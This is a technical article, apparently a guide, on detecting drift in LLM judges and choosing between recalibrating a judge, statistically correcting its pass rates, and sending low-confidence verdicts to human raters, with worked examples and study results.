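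Such an alarm is useful only if it shows what changed. If the pass rate on a dashboard falls from 90% to 80%, the product may be worse or the judge may be stricter. Recalibrating the judge makes sense if it has become stricter, but could hide a real problem if the product is worse. When disagreement with human raters rises, another possible cause is that the raters now read the rubric differently.

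### How a new model or prompt changes the scores

Providers update the models behind judges, and teams edit the prompts. Either change can alter the scores of identical items, and the direction is hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher by giving the same machine-learning research proposals to an older and a newer version of each of three open models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchors, but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals, which could be chance. The anchors were partly built from clean and flawed examples, so they may have exaggerated the effect on ordinary proposals.

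Mistral-Small 3.2 had a more serious fault. It gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A team watching only the average score, which was higher than its predecessor's, would have missed this and concluded that the judge had become lenient. If a team had used the scores to select the top 30% of proposals, the update would have changed 59% of the selection.

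Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on anchors before a new judge takes over. A team using the judge first checks whether it still distinguishes between items, then whether it ranks them in the same order, and finally whether all its scores have shifted up or down. Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the audit also gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

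A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 judges and successive releases of MiniMax. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 brought a robust improvement.

Prompt edits can have even larger effects. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study for a 2026 ICLR workshop, Yuchen Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of the judge prompt. The mean score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. With the first version, the judge marked every output as lacking the required three sections, and with the other two it marked every output as having them. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but they support Zhu's advice to keep the judge's version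 fixed and never pool scores from different versions.

The average can also stay almost constant while individual verdicts change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the judge's instructions, then reran each version unchanged. Some verdicts changed even in these reruns. When the instructions prioritized accuracy, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in the reruns, but the overall score barely moved, so an alarm based on the average would have missed the change.

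### Checks without new human labels

A team can detect some changes in a judge without human labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve judges that score essays, had every judge score the same 12 essays three times during data collection, because some providers can change the model they serve under a given name. If a judge's scores for the same essays shift more than they usually do between reruns, the judge has changed. Twelve essays can reveal a large change but probably not a subtle one.

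Teams can also watch the judge's scores in production. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the US retailer Target in which a judge rates the relevance of recommended products from 1 to 10. Every four hours, the system logs the judge's identity and compares the mean score with that of the previous seven days. A fall of 1.5 points triggers a warning. A slower check compares the last seven days with the last 30 and triggers a warning at 1.0 points. Operators chose these limits by judgment, and Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how quickly the checks catch a change or how often they give false warnings.

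Production scores alone can't show whether the judge has become stricter or the recommendations have become worse. Nesen and colleagues therefore designed these checks for use alongside regular re-scoring of a fixed set, which can reveal a change in the judge even when production scores look normal.

### Anchors and a running bet

*Who Drifted*, a preprint by Yitao Li, combines an anchor set with a statistical test that a team can check as often as it likes. Every few production items, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the system compares the score with the stored human label. The anchors and their labels never change, so only a change in the judge, and not a decline in the product, can affect this comparison.

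With scores and labels on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap for an anchor is

*g* = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human match, and a lower gap means the judge was harsher. The baseline *g*₀ is the average gap over all anchors when monitoring starts.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. An imaginary pot starts at 1. To bet that the judge has become stricter, the system multiplies the pot after each re-scored anchor by

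1 + λ × (*g*₀ − *g*),

where λ is the size of the bet. The system chooses λ from earlier gaps only, and caps it so that the pot can't become negative. A second pot, with the sign of the difference reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient.

Here are four steps for a judge that scores answers from 0 to 4, with a baseline of 0.5 and λ fixed at 1. One point on this scale equals 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, so a one-point change in score changes *g* by 0.125.

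| Anchor | Human label | Judge's score | *g* | Multiplier | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.23 |

If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average *g*₀, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair pot that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The alarm goes off when any pot reaches 100. There are ten pots, one for each direction on each of the five rubrics, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts and however often the team looks. The monthly check on 50 items described earlier had a 79% chance of a false alarm within a year.

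If the judge scored every anchor one point too low, the pot in the example would reach 100 after 40 anchors, or after 21 with the largest allowed bet of 2. When a change is small compared with the normal spread of the gaps, halving it roughly quadruples the number of anchors needed to detect it.

The guarantee depends on an exact baseline. The simulations in *Who Drifted* have one because they reuse stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores can vary between runs, as Yorke found. If the team scores each anchor only once at the start, the baseline will differ slightly from the judge's long-run average, and over a long enough period even that difference can trigger a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start reduces this difference.

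A long period without a change may also slow detection. In the experiments, the change came after only 60 re-scored anchors. The system sets the size of each bet from the average gap so far. If that average covers the whole history, as the paper's description suggests, it would hardly respond at first to a change after 6,000 anchors, so the bets would stay small. Restarting the pots from time to time would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

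### Assigning the alarm to the product or the judge

A second set of bets monitors the product's quality. A cheap judge scores every item, the main judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off when quality on any topic and rubric falls more than 0.05 below its normal level. The alarm can also go off because the main judge has become stricter, sometimes before the anchors reveal that change.

The method therefore waits before it attributes a product alarm to a source. If the anchor alarm has already gone off, or goes off within a set number of further items (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". Otherwise it is "system", meaning the product. With a guard window of 300, a product alarm at item 900 stays open until item 1,200, so an anchor alarm at item 1,100 would make the verdict "judge".

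If both the judge and the product have changed, the verdict is "judge", because the team can't trust a product alarm from a judge that has changed. The product may still have a problem after a "judge" verdict, so the team needs to check it, ideally with human labels.

### What the simulations found

*Who Drifted* tested the method on HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant responses that people rated on five rubrics, and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries rated on four. The main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. Each condition had 60 runs.

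One real change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, though the paper calls this a silent version bump. The switch raised the mean score on eight of the nine rubrics by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest shift would be about 0.65 points on Target's ten-point scale, too small to trigger either of Target's warnings.

The other real change kept the model but used a stricter prompt, which told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two scores. This lowered the mean score on eight rubrics by 0.04 to 0.23.

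Detection of the model change depended heavily on the anchors.

| Anchors | Judge re-scores one every | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 items | 100% | 83% |

The number of anchors and the rate of re-scoring rose together, so the table doesn't show which one helped. After the change, the judge did about 45 re-scorings in the first row and 180 in the last. Each re-scoring draws one anchor at random, so detection speed probably depends mainly on the rate, while a larger set makes the anchors more representative. If that is right, a team with few human labels could get much of the benefit by re-scoring 50 anchors more often.

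In the HelpSteer2 runs with 200 anchors, the alarm typically came 498 items after the change, which corresponds to about 100 re-scored anchors. Processing that many items might take an hour on a busy service and months on a small one.

The paper also compared the running bet with two older methods on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% significance level and is repeated after every new anchor. The paper describes this as standard industry practice but cites no survey. The Page–Hinkley test, from 1954, adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The paper set this limit using 60 other streams without a change.

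| Method | False alarms, no change | Model change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running bet | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

In each cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR. The running bet's detection rate for the model change is 97% here but 100% in the previous table, even though the setup is the same, perhaps because this comparison leaves out alarms that came before the change. On HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley detected the model change no more often than it raised false alarms, so it was useless there. The z-test raised an alarm on three-quarters of healthy streams, so a team would soon ignore it, even though its detection rates look respectable.

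The stricter prompt was the real test of attribution because it lowers the product's scores, and the product monitor only looks for declines. The more lenient model therefore couldn't cause a false product alarm. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the stricter prompt's effect to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. Extending the window to 300 items reduced these errors to 10. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more, the same extension reduced them from 5 to 0. Half of the runs also included a real decline in the product, and the paper still counts "judge" as the correct answer for those.

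Re-scoring too few anchors can make attribution much less accurate. When the judge's scores were artificially lowered by 0.25, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs with 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items. It never did so with 200 anchors and one re-scoring every five items. The larger setup costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item, and the anchors account for a little under a third of that cost.

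These results are promising but narrow. The 60 runs for each condition reuse the same stored scores, so they vary in which items appear and in what order, but not in how the judge changes. Both real changes involve Gemini models. Detection rates on live traffic could be quite different, especially for judges whose scores vary between runs.

### Small changes and constant faults

With enough anchors, the test will detect almost any lasting shift in the average gap, including one too small to matter. The model change moved scores by less than a third of a point on HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scale. A developer choosing between two chatbots that differ by a full point could safely ignore that shift, but it might matter for items close to a pass mark.

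A team can build in a tolerance by betting only against changes larger than a chosen size δ. For a stricter judge, the multiplier becomes

1 + λ × (*g*₀ − δ/2 − *g*),

and the limit on false alarms then also covers any fall of up to δ in the average score. The product monitor already allows 0.05 in this way, but the anchor test has no such allowance. Choosing δ means setting a threshold again, this time for the size of a change, and statistics alone can't determine what it should be.

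The test also responds to improvements. If a provider's update makes an overly lenient judge agree better with the human labels, the gap changes and triggers the alarm. After any alarm, the team should check whether agreement has risen or fallen before changing anything.

A test for change won't detect a judge that was poor from the start, because its errors are part of the baseline. The telecom company's database judge, whose kappa with human raters was only 0.04, could have stayed in production indefinitely as long as it remained equally bad. The team therefore also needs to require a minimum level of agreement when it approves the judge.

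A judge can get much worse without anyone noticing if its errors cancel. Suppose a pass/fail judge wrongly passes 5 of 100 anchors and wrongly fails another 5, so its average score equals the average human label. If both kinds of error rise to 20, disagreement increases from 10% to 40%, but the average gap is still zero and the bets remain fair. The real model change had a milder effect of this kind. On HelpSteer2's correctness rubric, it moved the mean score by only 0.008 but changed the scores of 30% of the items.

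A team could use the same kind of bet on other measures, such as the disagreement rate. It could also run one bet on the anchors that humans passed and another on those they failed, which would track pass-recall and fail-recall separately. The shortage of failures in production samples doesn't limit these two bets, because the team can build an anchor set with 100 passes and 100 failures.

Changes that affect only one topic are harder to detect because the method pools anchors from all topics. If the judge becomes stricter only on coding questions, and these make up a tenth of the anchors, the average gap moves a tenth as much as the gap on coding questions. Separate bets for each topic would be more sensitive to such a change, but each topic would have fewer anchors, and the alarm level would have to rise to keep the same limit on false alarms.

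### New kinds of item

Anchors date from before monitoring starts, so they can't show how the judge handles newer items. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined 192 real cases of prompts shifting after models were deployed, and found that even moderate shifts were associated with large drops in performance. The study didn't test judges, but a judge is also a language model and has to grade the answers to those new prompts.

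Anchor essays from before AI-generated essays were common would not have revealed that ETS's engine scored AI-generated essays higher than people did, because the engine still scored the old essays the same way. To find this kind of problem, a team needs fresh human labels, like those the Netflix team collects every week.

Adding recent items to the anchor set helps, but if the judge has already drifted slightly, a baseline calculated from its current scores will include that drift. Keeping the old anchors and their original baseline alongside the new ones lets the team still detect it.

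### Changes in human standards

Human labels can also become outdated because people change their minds about what a good answer is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded.

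Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most names. Others added criteria when they noticed new kinds of error, and some went back to change earlier grades. One participant asked whether keeping the checks up to date would mean repeating the whole process.

The study shows that the first labels a team collects may not reflect the standard it settles on. Attune, a later scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives its criteria from the outputs for this reason. The study included only nine people working on a single task, so it can't show how common such changes are, and the changes happened within one session rather than over months.

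In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, without being told it would reappear. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings of that idea was 0.59, so individual researchers were often inconsistent. The second rating was on average 0.44 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. The data therefore don't establish that the researchers became more lenient overall, despite the paper's title.

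Between the rounds, the researchers fitted an LLM judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for the idea repeated in both rounds, the difference was −0.16. The interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. Repeating an idea is a useful check on a judge, because without it the researchers would have credited the judge with the whole improvement.

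When standards change, the anchors' frozen labels can mislead in two ways. A judge that stays the same still matches the old labels, so no alarm shows that its standard is out of date. If the team updates the judge to the new standard, it agrees less with the old labels and triggers an alarm even though it has improved.

Current raters can relabel some of the old anchors, without seeing the earlier labels, to check whether human standards have changed. Disagreement on new production items can rise for any of the reasons in the table, and the two tests on old anchors help distinguish them.

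| What changed | Current judge re-scores old anchors | Current raters re-label old anchors |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Scores shift | Labels stay about the same |
| Human standards | Scores stay about the same | Labels shift |
| The product or the kinds of item | Scores stay about the same | Labels stay about the same |

Raters are inconsistent, so some labels will change even if the standard hasn't. The direction of the changes therefore matters more than their number. Suppose raters re-label 100 anchors and 20 labels change. If ten go from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass, the cause is probably inconsistency. If 18 go from pass to fail, the raters have almost certainly become stricter. A split of 14 to 6 would be unclear, since inconsistency alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

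It is best to identify the source of a change before recalibrating the judge. *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors* (tianpan.co) argues that a team that repeatedly tunes its judge to its current raters makes the two drift together. If a new group of raters is more lenient and the team adjusts the judge to match, agreement looks good again and the reported pass rate rises, even though the product hasn't improved. The old labels are then the only record of the earlier standard, so the team should keep them even after replacing them for daily use.

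## Recalibrating the judge, correcting its results or sending cases to people

Even when a team has traced high disagreement to its judge, recalibration may not be the best response. The team can also leave the judge unchanged and correct the totals it reports, or keep only the judge's confident verdicts and send the other cases to people.

### What Netflix's rubric tuning achieved

Kong and colleagues tested how much the written reasons contribute to their rubric tuning. They compared the full method with a simpler version that used only the judge's wrong verdicts, not the texts it correctly failed, but for the wrong reason. In the full method, another model checks whether the judge's reason matches the rater's. This model agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs.

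Both versions tuned a judge for each of the three mandatory criteria. The team ran the comparison eight times, each time dividing the labelled texts differently into one part for tuning, one for choosing the best rubric and one for the final test.

- On the first criterion, the full method raised fail-recall more than the simpler version did, but pass-recall fell.
- On the second, the original rubric was already close to the maximum, and the two versions gave indistinguishable results.
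- On the third, every rubric that the simpler version wrote made fail-recall collapse, so the procedure kept what was essentially the original. The full method raised fail-recall and slightly improved pass-recall.

The second result shows that recalibration helps little when a judge is already near its ceiling, even if a trigger for it has been met. The third shows why a team should always test a new rubric against the old one and be ready to keep the old one. The evidence is limited, because all eight runs draw their texts from the same set of about 900, and Kong and colleagues didn't compare their method with other ways of improving prompts.

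The fall in pass-recall on the first criterion was a deliberate trade. The procedure picks the rubric with the highest value of

3 × fail-recall + pass-recall + share of human-failed texts that the judge rejects for the raters' reason.

One extra point of fail-recall can therefore make up for almost three lost points of pass-recall. Netflix accepts this because the system rewrites a good text that the judge wrongly rejects, but can't take back a bad one that a member has already seen.

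A recalibration that makes this trade can increase the disagreement rate. For example, recalibrating the lenient judge from the first section to match the symmetric one would cut false passes by 70%, but it would raise disagreement from 8% to 15% on a product with a 95% pass rate. A team that evaluated the recalibration by the disagreement rate would reverse it.

### The costs of recalibration

Recalibration requires some labels to find the judge's errors and separate labels to test the new version. Netflix's method also requires a written reason for every text that a rater fails.

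Reusing the same labels for both purposes makes the new version look better than it is. Suppose a team writes ten rubrics that all have a true fail-recall of 80%, and tests them on 50 bad items. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. The overestimate is usually smaller in practice because similar rubrics tend to miss the same items, but the team still needs a fresh sample to estimate the true figure.

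Even a fresh sample can mislead if the team compares it with the one that set off the trigger. If a judge's true disagreement rate is 10%, the samples that set off the rule of 8 disagreements in 50 have an average rate of 17.6%, because the rule selects samples in which disagreement was high by chance. The next sample will average 10% even if the team does nothing, so a useless recalibration would seem to remove more than 40% of the disagreement. Running the old and new judges on the same fresh items avoids this problem.

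Recalibration also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. When humans would pass 80% of items, the lenient judge passes 85% and the symmetric judge passes 71%. A team that switched from the lenient judge to the symmetric one would see its pass rate drop 14 points with no change in the product. To compare results across the switch, the team has to rescore stored items with the new judge, as Texas did with its engine, but it doesn't need new human labels.

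Netflix reduces the risk of a bad change by keeping the previous rubric so that it can switch back.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the team only needs an accurate total, it can correct the figure instead. The judge passes most of the good items and some of the bad ones, so

observed pass rate = true pass rate × pass-recall + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − fail-recall).

Solving this for the true pass rate gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

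true pass rate = (observed pass rate + fail-recall − 1) / (fail-recall + pass-recall − 1).

The lenient judge has a fail-recall of 0.50 and a pass-recall of 0.9375 before rounding. Correcting its observed pass rate of 0.85 gives 0.35 / 0.4375 = 0.80, which matches the human raters' pass rate.

The lenient judge also understates differences between products. If one product's true pass rate is 80% and another's is 90%, the judge's figures are 85% and 89.4%, a difference of only 4.4 points. The correction recovers the full 10-point difference.

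The price is a wider margin of error. The formula divides by 0.4375, so an error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes 2.3 points in the result. Errors in the two recalls grow in the same way. With *n* judged items, and with *m*₀ human-failed and *m*₁ human-passed items in the labelled sample, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *P*(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ ] / (*F* + *P* − 1)²,

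where *p* is the observed pass rate, *F* is fail-recall and *P* is pass-recall. Judging more items shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. They estimated six models' win rates, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The correction removed most of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

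### When a judge is worth adding to human labels

A team that has human labels could ignore the judge and report the share of labelled items that people passed. In the table, a team has human labels for 200 randomly chosen items and 10,000 further verdicts from the judge, and the true pass rate is 80%. The human labels alone would give a margin of ±5.5 points.

| Judge | Fail-recall / pass-recall | Margin with the correction formula | Margin with the most precise method | Human labels this is worth |
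|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% / 94% | ±10.0 | ±4.8 | about 260 |
| Symmetric | 85% / 85% | ±7.2 | ±4.4 | about 320 |
| Very accurate | 95% / 95% | ±3.5 | ±2.9 | about 710 |

With the lenient or the symmetric judge, the correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge. If a judge's recalls are equal, they must be at least 85.4% to meet Lee and colleagues' condition for beating human labels when the true pass rate is 50%. The minimum rises to 89% when the pass rate is 80%, and to 96% when it is 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

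The "most precise method" in the table starts from the judge's verdicts instead of the human labels. Of the 170 items that the lenient judge passed, humans also passed 150, or 88%. Of the 30 that it failed, humans passed 10, or 33%. The team applies these two shares to the new verdicts: 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.80. If the mix of good and bad items stays the same, this is always at least slightly more precise than using human labels alone. But if the true pass rate fell to 60%, the lenient judge would pass 76% of items. This method would then give 75%, while the correction formula would still give the correct 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer their formula for this reason.

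The last column of the table also shows how little a mediocre judge adds. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a general limit of this kind in 2025, in a paper subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". At the frontier, where the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, adding any number of verdicts helps no more than doubling the human labels would. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) describes this as an aggregate limit on a judge's value. The very accurate judge in the table exceeds the limit because it is right 95% of the time about a product that is right only 80% of the time.

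### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new items as on the labelled ones. A new version of the product can break this assumption. Suppose a new chatbot has the same true pass rate of 80%, but its wrong answers are more fluent, and the lenient judge catches only 40% of them instead of 50%. The observed pass rate rises from 85% to 87%, and the formula, still using the old error rates, corrects this to 84.6%. The correction has increased a false gain from 2 points to 4.6 while making the result look more trustworthy.

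The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the lenient judge passes 95% of items, the corrected pass rate is 103%. This may be due to sampling error, or the old error rates may no longer apply.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of items, such as short and long answers, and then combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different estimator, constrained maximum likelihood, which can also treat groups separately. Both approaches need labels in every group. If a team divides the 200-item sample into four equal groups, each group has only about ten bad items for estimating fail-recall.

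The most direct protection is to label some answers from every version the team compares. The team can use those labels to check whether the judge's error rates have changed and to correct its results.

### Adjusting single scores

Correcting the total doesn't change individual verdicts. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Bridge that adjusts each score without changing the judge. It uses a small set of human labels to learn how features such as an answer's length make the judge's scores differ from people's, then removes that effect from each new score.

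Suppose the judge gives a long answer a 73% chance of being good, which is 1.0 in log-odds. If the human labels show that length alone adds 1.5 to the judge's log-odds, subtracting that leaves −0.5, or 38%, and the answer fails. In tests with six judges on two benchmarks, this adjustment brought the scores closer to human ratings.

This can fix errors that follow a pattern the team has measured, but when the judge can't reliably determine whether an answer is right, the team needs another source of judgment.

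### Accepting only confident verdicts

Selective judging escalates every verdict whose confidence falls below a threshold, and that threshold is hard to choose. *Trust or Escalate* tested taking GPT-4's confidence at face value on chatbot data. When the target was 85% agreement with humans, accepting every verdict above 85% confidence met the target in only 0.1% of runs.

The paper's own method chooses the level from human labels, in three steps:

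1. Collect human preferences for about 500 pairs of answers.
2. Have the judge compare each pair five times. Each time, its prompt contains a different set of example judgments, which imitates asking five different people. The average probability is the judge's confidence.
3. Start with a very high confidence level and lower it gradually. At each level, count the disagreements among the accepted verdicts and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. Stop before the bound exceeds the limit.

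Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement and the judge has accepted 200 pairs. The upper bound on true disagreement stays below 10% only if the judge and the human raters disagree on at most 14 of those pairs, or 7%. With this margin, the method chooses a confidence level that keeps true disagreement within the limit at least 90% of the time. When several judges work in sequence, from the cheapest to the most expensive, the same procedure sets a confidence level for each.

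*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures confidence differently. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the method averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first but only 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the method treats the case as doubtful.

SCOPE also allows more errors. With 200 accepted pairs and a 10% limit, it permits 19 disagreements instead of 14, because it guarantees only that disagreement will stay within the limit on average. Disagreement in the tests averaged 9.7% to 9.9%, so close to the limit that many individual runs must have exceeded it. A team that will set its confidence level only once has good reason to prefer the stricter guarantee.

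The table shows coverage, the share of cases in which a judge was confident enough to decide. The figures for SCOPE are for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Cases | Target agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Summaries | 80% | 78% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | Summaries | 90% | 56% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | Summaries | 95% | 29% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 80% | 79% |
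| *Trust or Escalate* | Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 90% | 48% |
| SCOPE | RewardBench | 90% | 94% |
| SCOPE | Chatbot Arena | 90% | 58% |
| SCOPE | MT-Bench | 90% | 54% |
| SCOPE | MT-Bench | 95% | 7% |

When Llama judged all the MT-Bench pairs, it disagreed with the human preference on 24.5% of them. Keeping only its confident verdicts reduced disagreement to 9.8% but left 46% of the pairs for someone else to decide. Lowering the limit on disagreement to 5% left 93% of them undecided. SCOPE's tests exclude pairs that people rated as ties, so coverage could be even lower on ordinary data.

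*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes the same tradeoff between coverage and accuracy. A team loses less coverage when its confidence measure is better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that *Trust or Escalate* assumes disagreement always falls as confidence rises, which may not be true. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking* trains a separate confidence estimator and reports that this meets the target agreement more often.

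*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge search the web and try again when its confidence on a factual question is low, and flags the case for a person only if its confidence is still too low. With an error limit of 20%, the method accepted about 45% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without a web search. It uses a pair of confidence thresholds, one for each attempt, and picks the best of many pairs. Its basic proof covers only a pair fixed in advance, so the paper also reports a more cautious version that accounts for choosing among many pairs.

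### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. *Trust or Escalate* tested a moderate change by setting the confidence levels on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. Agreement still met the target in more than 90% of runs, but coverage at the 90% target was 32%, compared with 48% when both sets came from the same chatbots. If the judge itself changes, the same confidence may mean something different, so the team has to set the levels again after any update.

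The guarantee also covers the accepted verdicts as a whole, so it can be useless for a gate. On a product with a 95% pass rate, a confident "lazy judge" would meet a 10% limit while sending no cases to people and catching no bad items. This problem doesn't show up in the published tests because they mostly compare two answers, where neither verdict is much more common than the other.

A team that runs a gate should instead limit the share of bad items that the judge confidently passes. To be 90% sure that this share is below 10%, the team needs 22 items that humans failed if the judge confidently passes none of them, or 38 if the judge confidently passes one. In a random sample from a product with a 5% failure rate, finding 22 such items takes about 440 human labels.

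Even then, some bad items will get through. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers similar guarantees, warns that they don't certify a verdict as correct and that high-stakes uses still need human oversight.

### Which cases to send to people

The simplest way to find doubtful cases is to ask the judge how confident it is, but its answer often doesn't help. In the SCOPE tests, a correct verdict had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 45% to 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Using the average of the judge's internal probabilities over both orders of the answers instead raised this to between 69% and 82%, but some providers don't supply those probabilities.

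Lail found a stranger pattern with a recent model, gpt-5.6-terra. The model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how often each side would come up. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when the description was detailed and its predictions were almost perfect.

Lail also distinguishes between two kinds of doubt. The judge may be unable to predict what people would say, or it may predict that they would disagree. Another human label can reduce the first kind of doubt but not the second. Lail had the judge predict how labels would be split for 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, then added extra human labels for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing the pairs where the first kind of doubt appeared greatest removed 83% more error from the predictions than choosing those with the greatest total uncertainty.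 However, choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked almost as well.

These results suggest sending people different cases for different purposes. Disputed items do little to improve the judge when a team collects labels for that purpose, but when the team runs a gate, someone still has to decide on them. A panel is safer than a single rater if a second person would often have decided differently. In *Trust or Escalate*, an average of 90% of annotators shared the majority view on the cases that the judges accepted, but only 82% did on the cases they declined.

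### Choosing a response for each use

A team that reports only a pass rate can correct it if it knows the judge's error rates, whether disagreement is 10% or 30%, so high disagreement alone is not a reason to recalibrate. The margin of error on the corrected rate is a better trigger. If it is too wide for the decision at hand, more human labels or a better judge will narrow it. With a judge as weak as the lenient one, the team may do better to report the pass rate from the human labels alone.

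When a team compares two versions of a product and the judge's error rates are the same for both, correction changes the size of the gap but not which version is ahead. In that case, the team may not need to do anything unless the size of the gap matters. If the error rates differ, the judge may put the wrong version ahead, so the labelled sample should include answers from both versions. Recalibrating between the two measurements is the worst option, unless the team scores both sets of answers again.

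A gate needs correct verdicts on individual items, so low fail-recall is a good reason to recalibrate. While the team writes and tests a new rubric, it can send the judge's less confident passes to people.

When another model uses the judge's feedback to revise a text, as at Netflix, only recalibration fully addresses the problem. If the judge correctly rejects a text but gives the wrong reason, the error doesn't count as a disagreement or affect the pass rate, but it leads the other model to fix the wrong thing. To find such cases, the team has to compare the judge's reasons with the raters'.

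## How the stakes should change the threshold

None of the thresholds described so far accounts for how much harm an error does. A judge that misses one bad item in five may be good enough for film descriptions but far too weak for medication alerts. If a team can estimate, even roughly, the financial cost of the judge's errors and of a recalibration, it can calculate how much worse the judge has to get before recalibrating would save money.

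### Calculating the threshold

Suppose the judge decides which items reach users. Recalibration pays when the expected saving is greater than its cost:

*N* × *f* × *c* × (*m* − *m*′) > *K*

Here *N* is the number of items the judge will grade before the next review, *f* is the share of them that humans would fail, and *c* is the cost of a false pass. The miss rate *m* is the share of items humans would fail that the judge now passes (1 minus fail-recall), and *m*′ is the miss rate the team expects after recalibration. *K* is the cost of recalibrating, including labels, staff time and testing.

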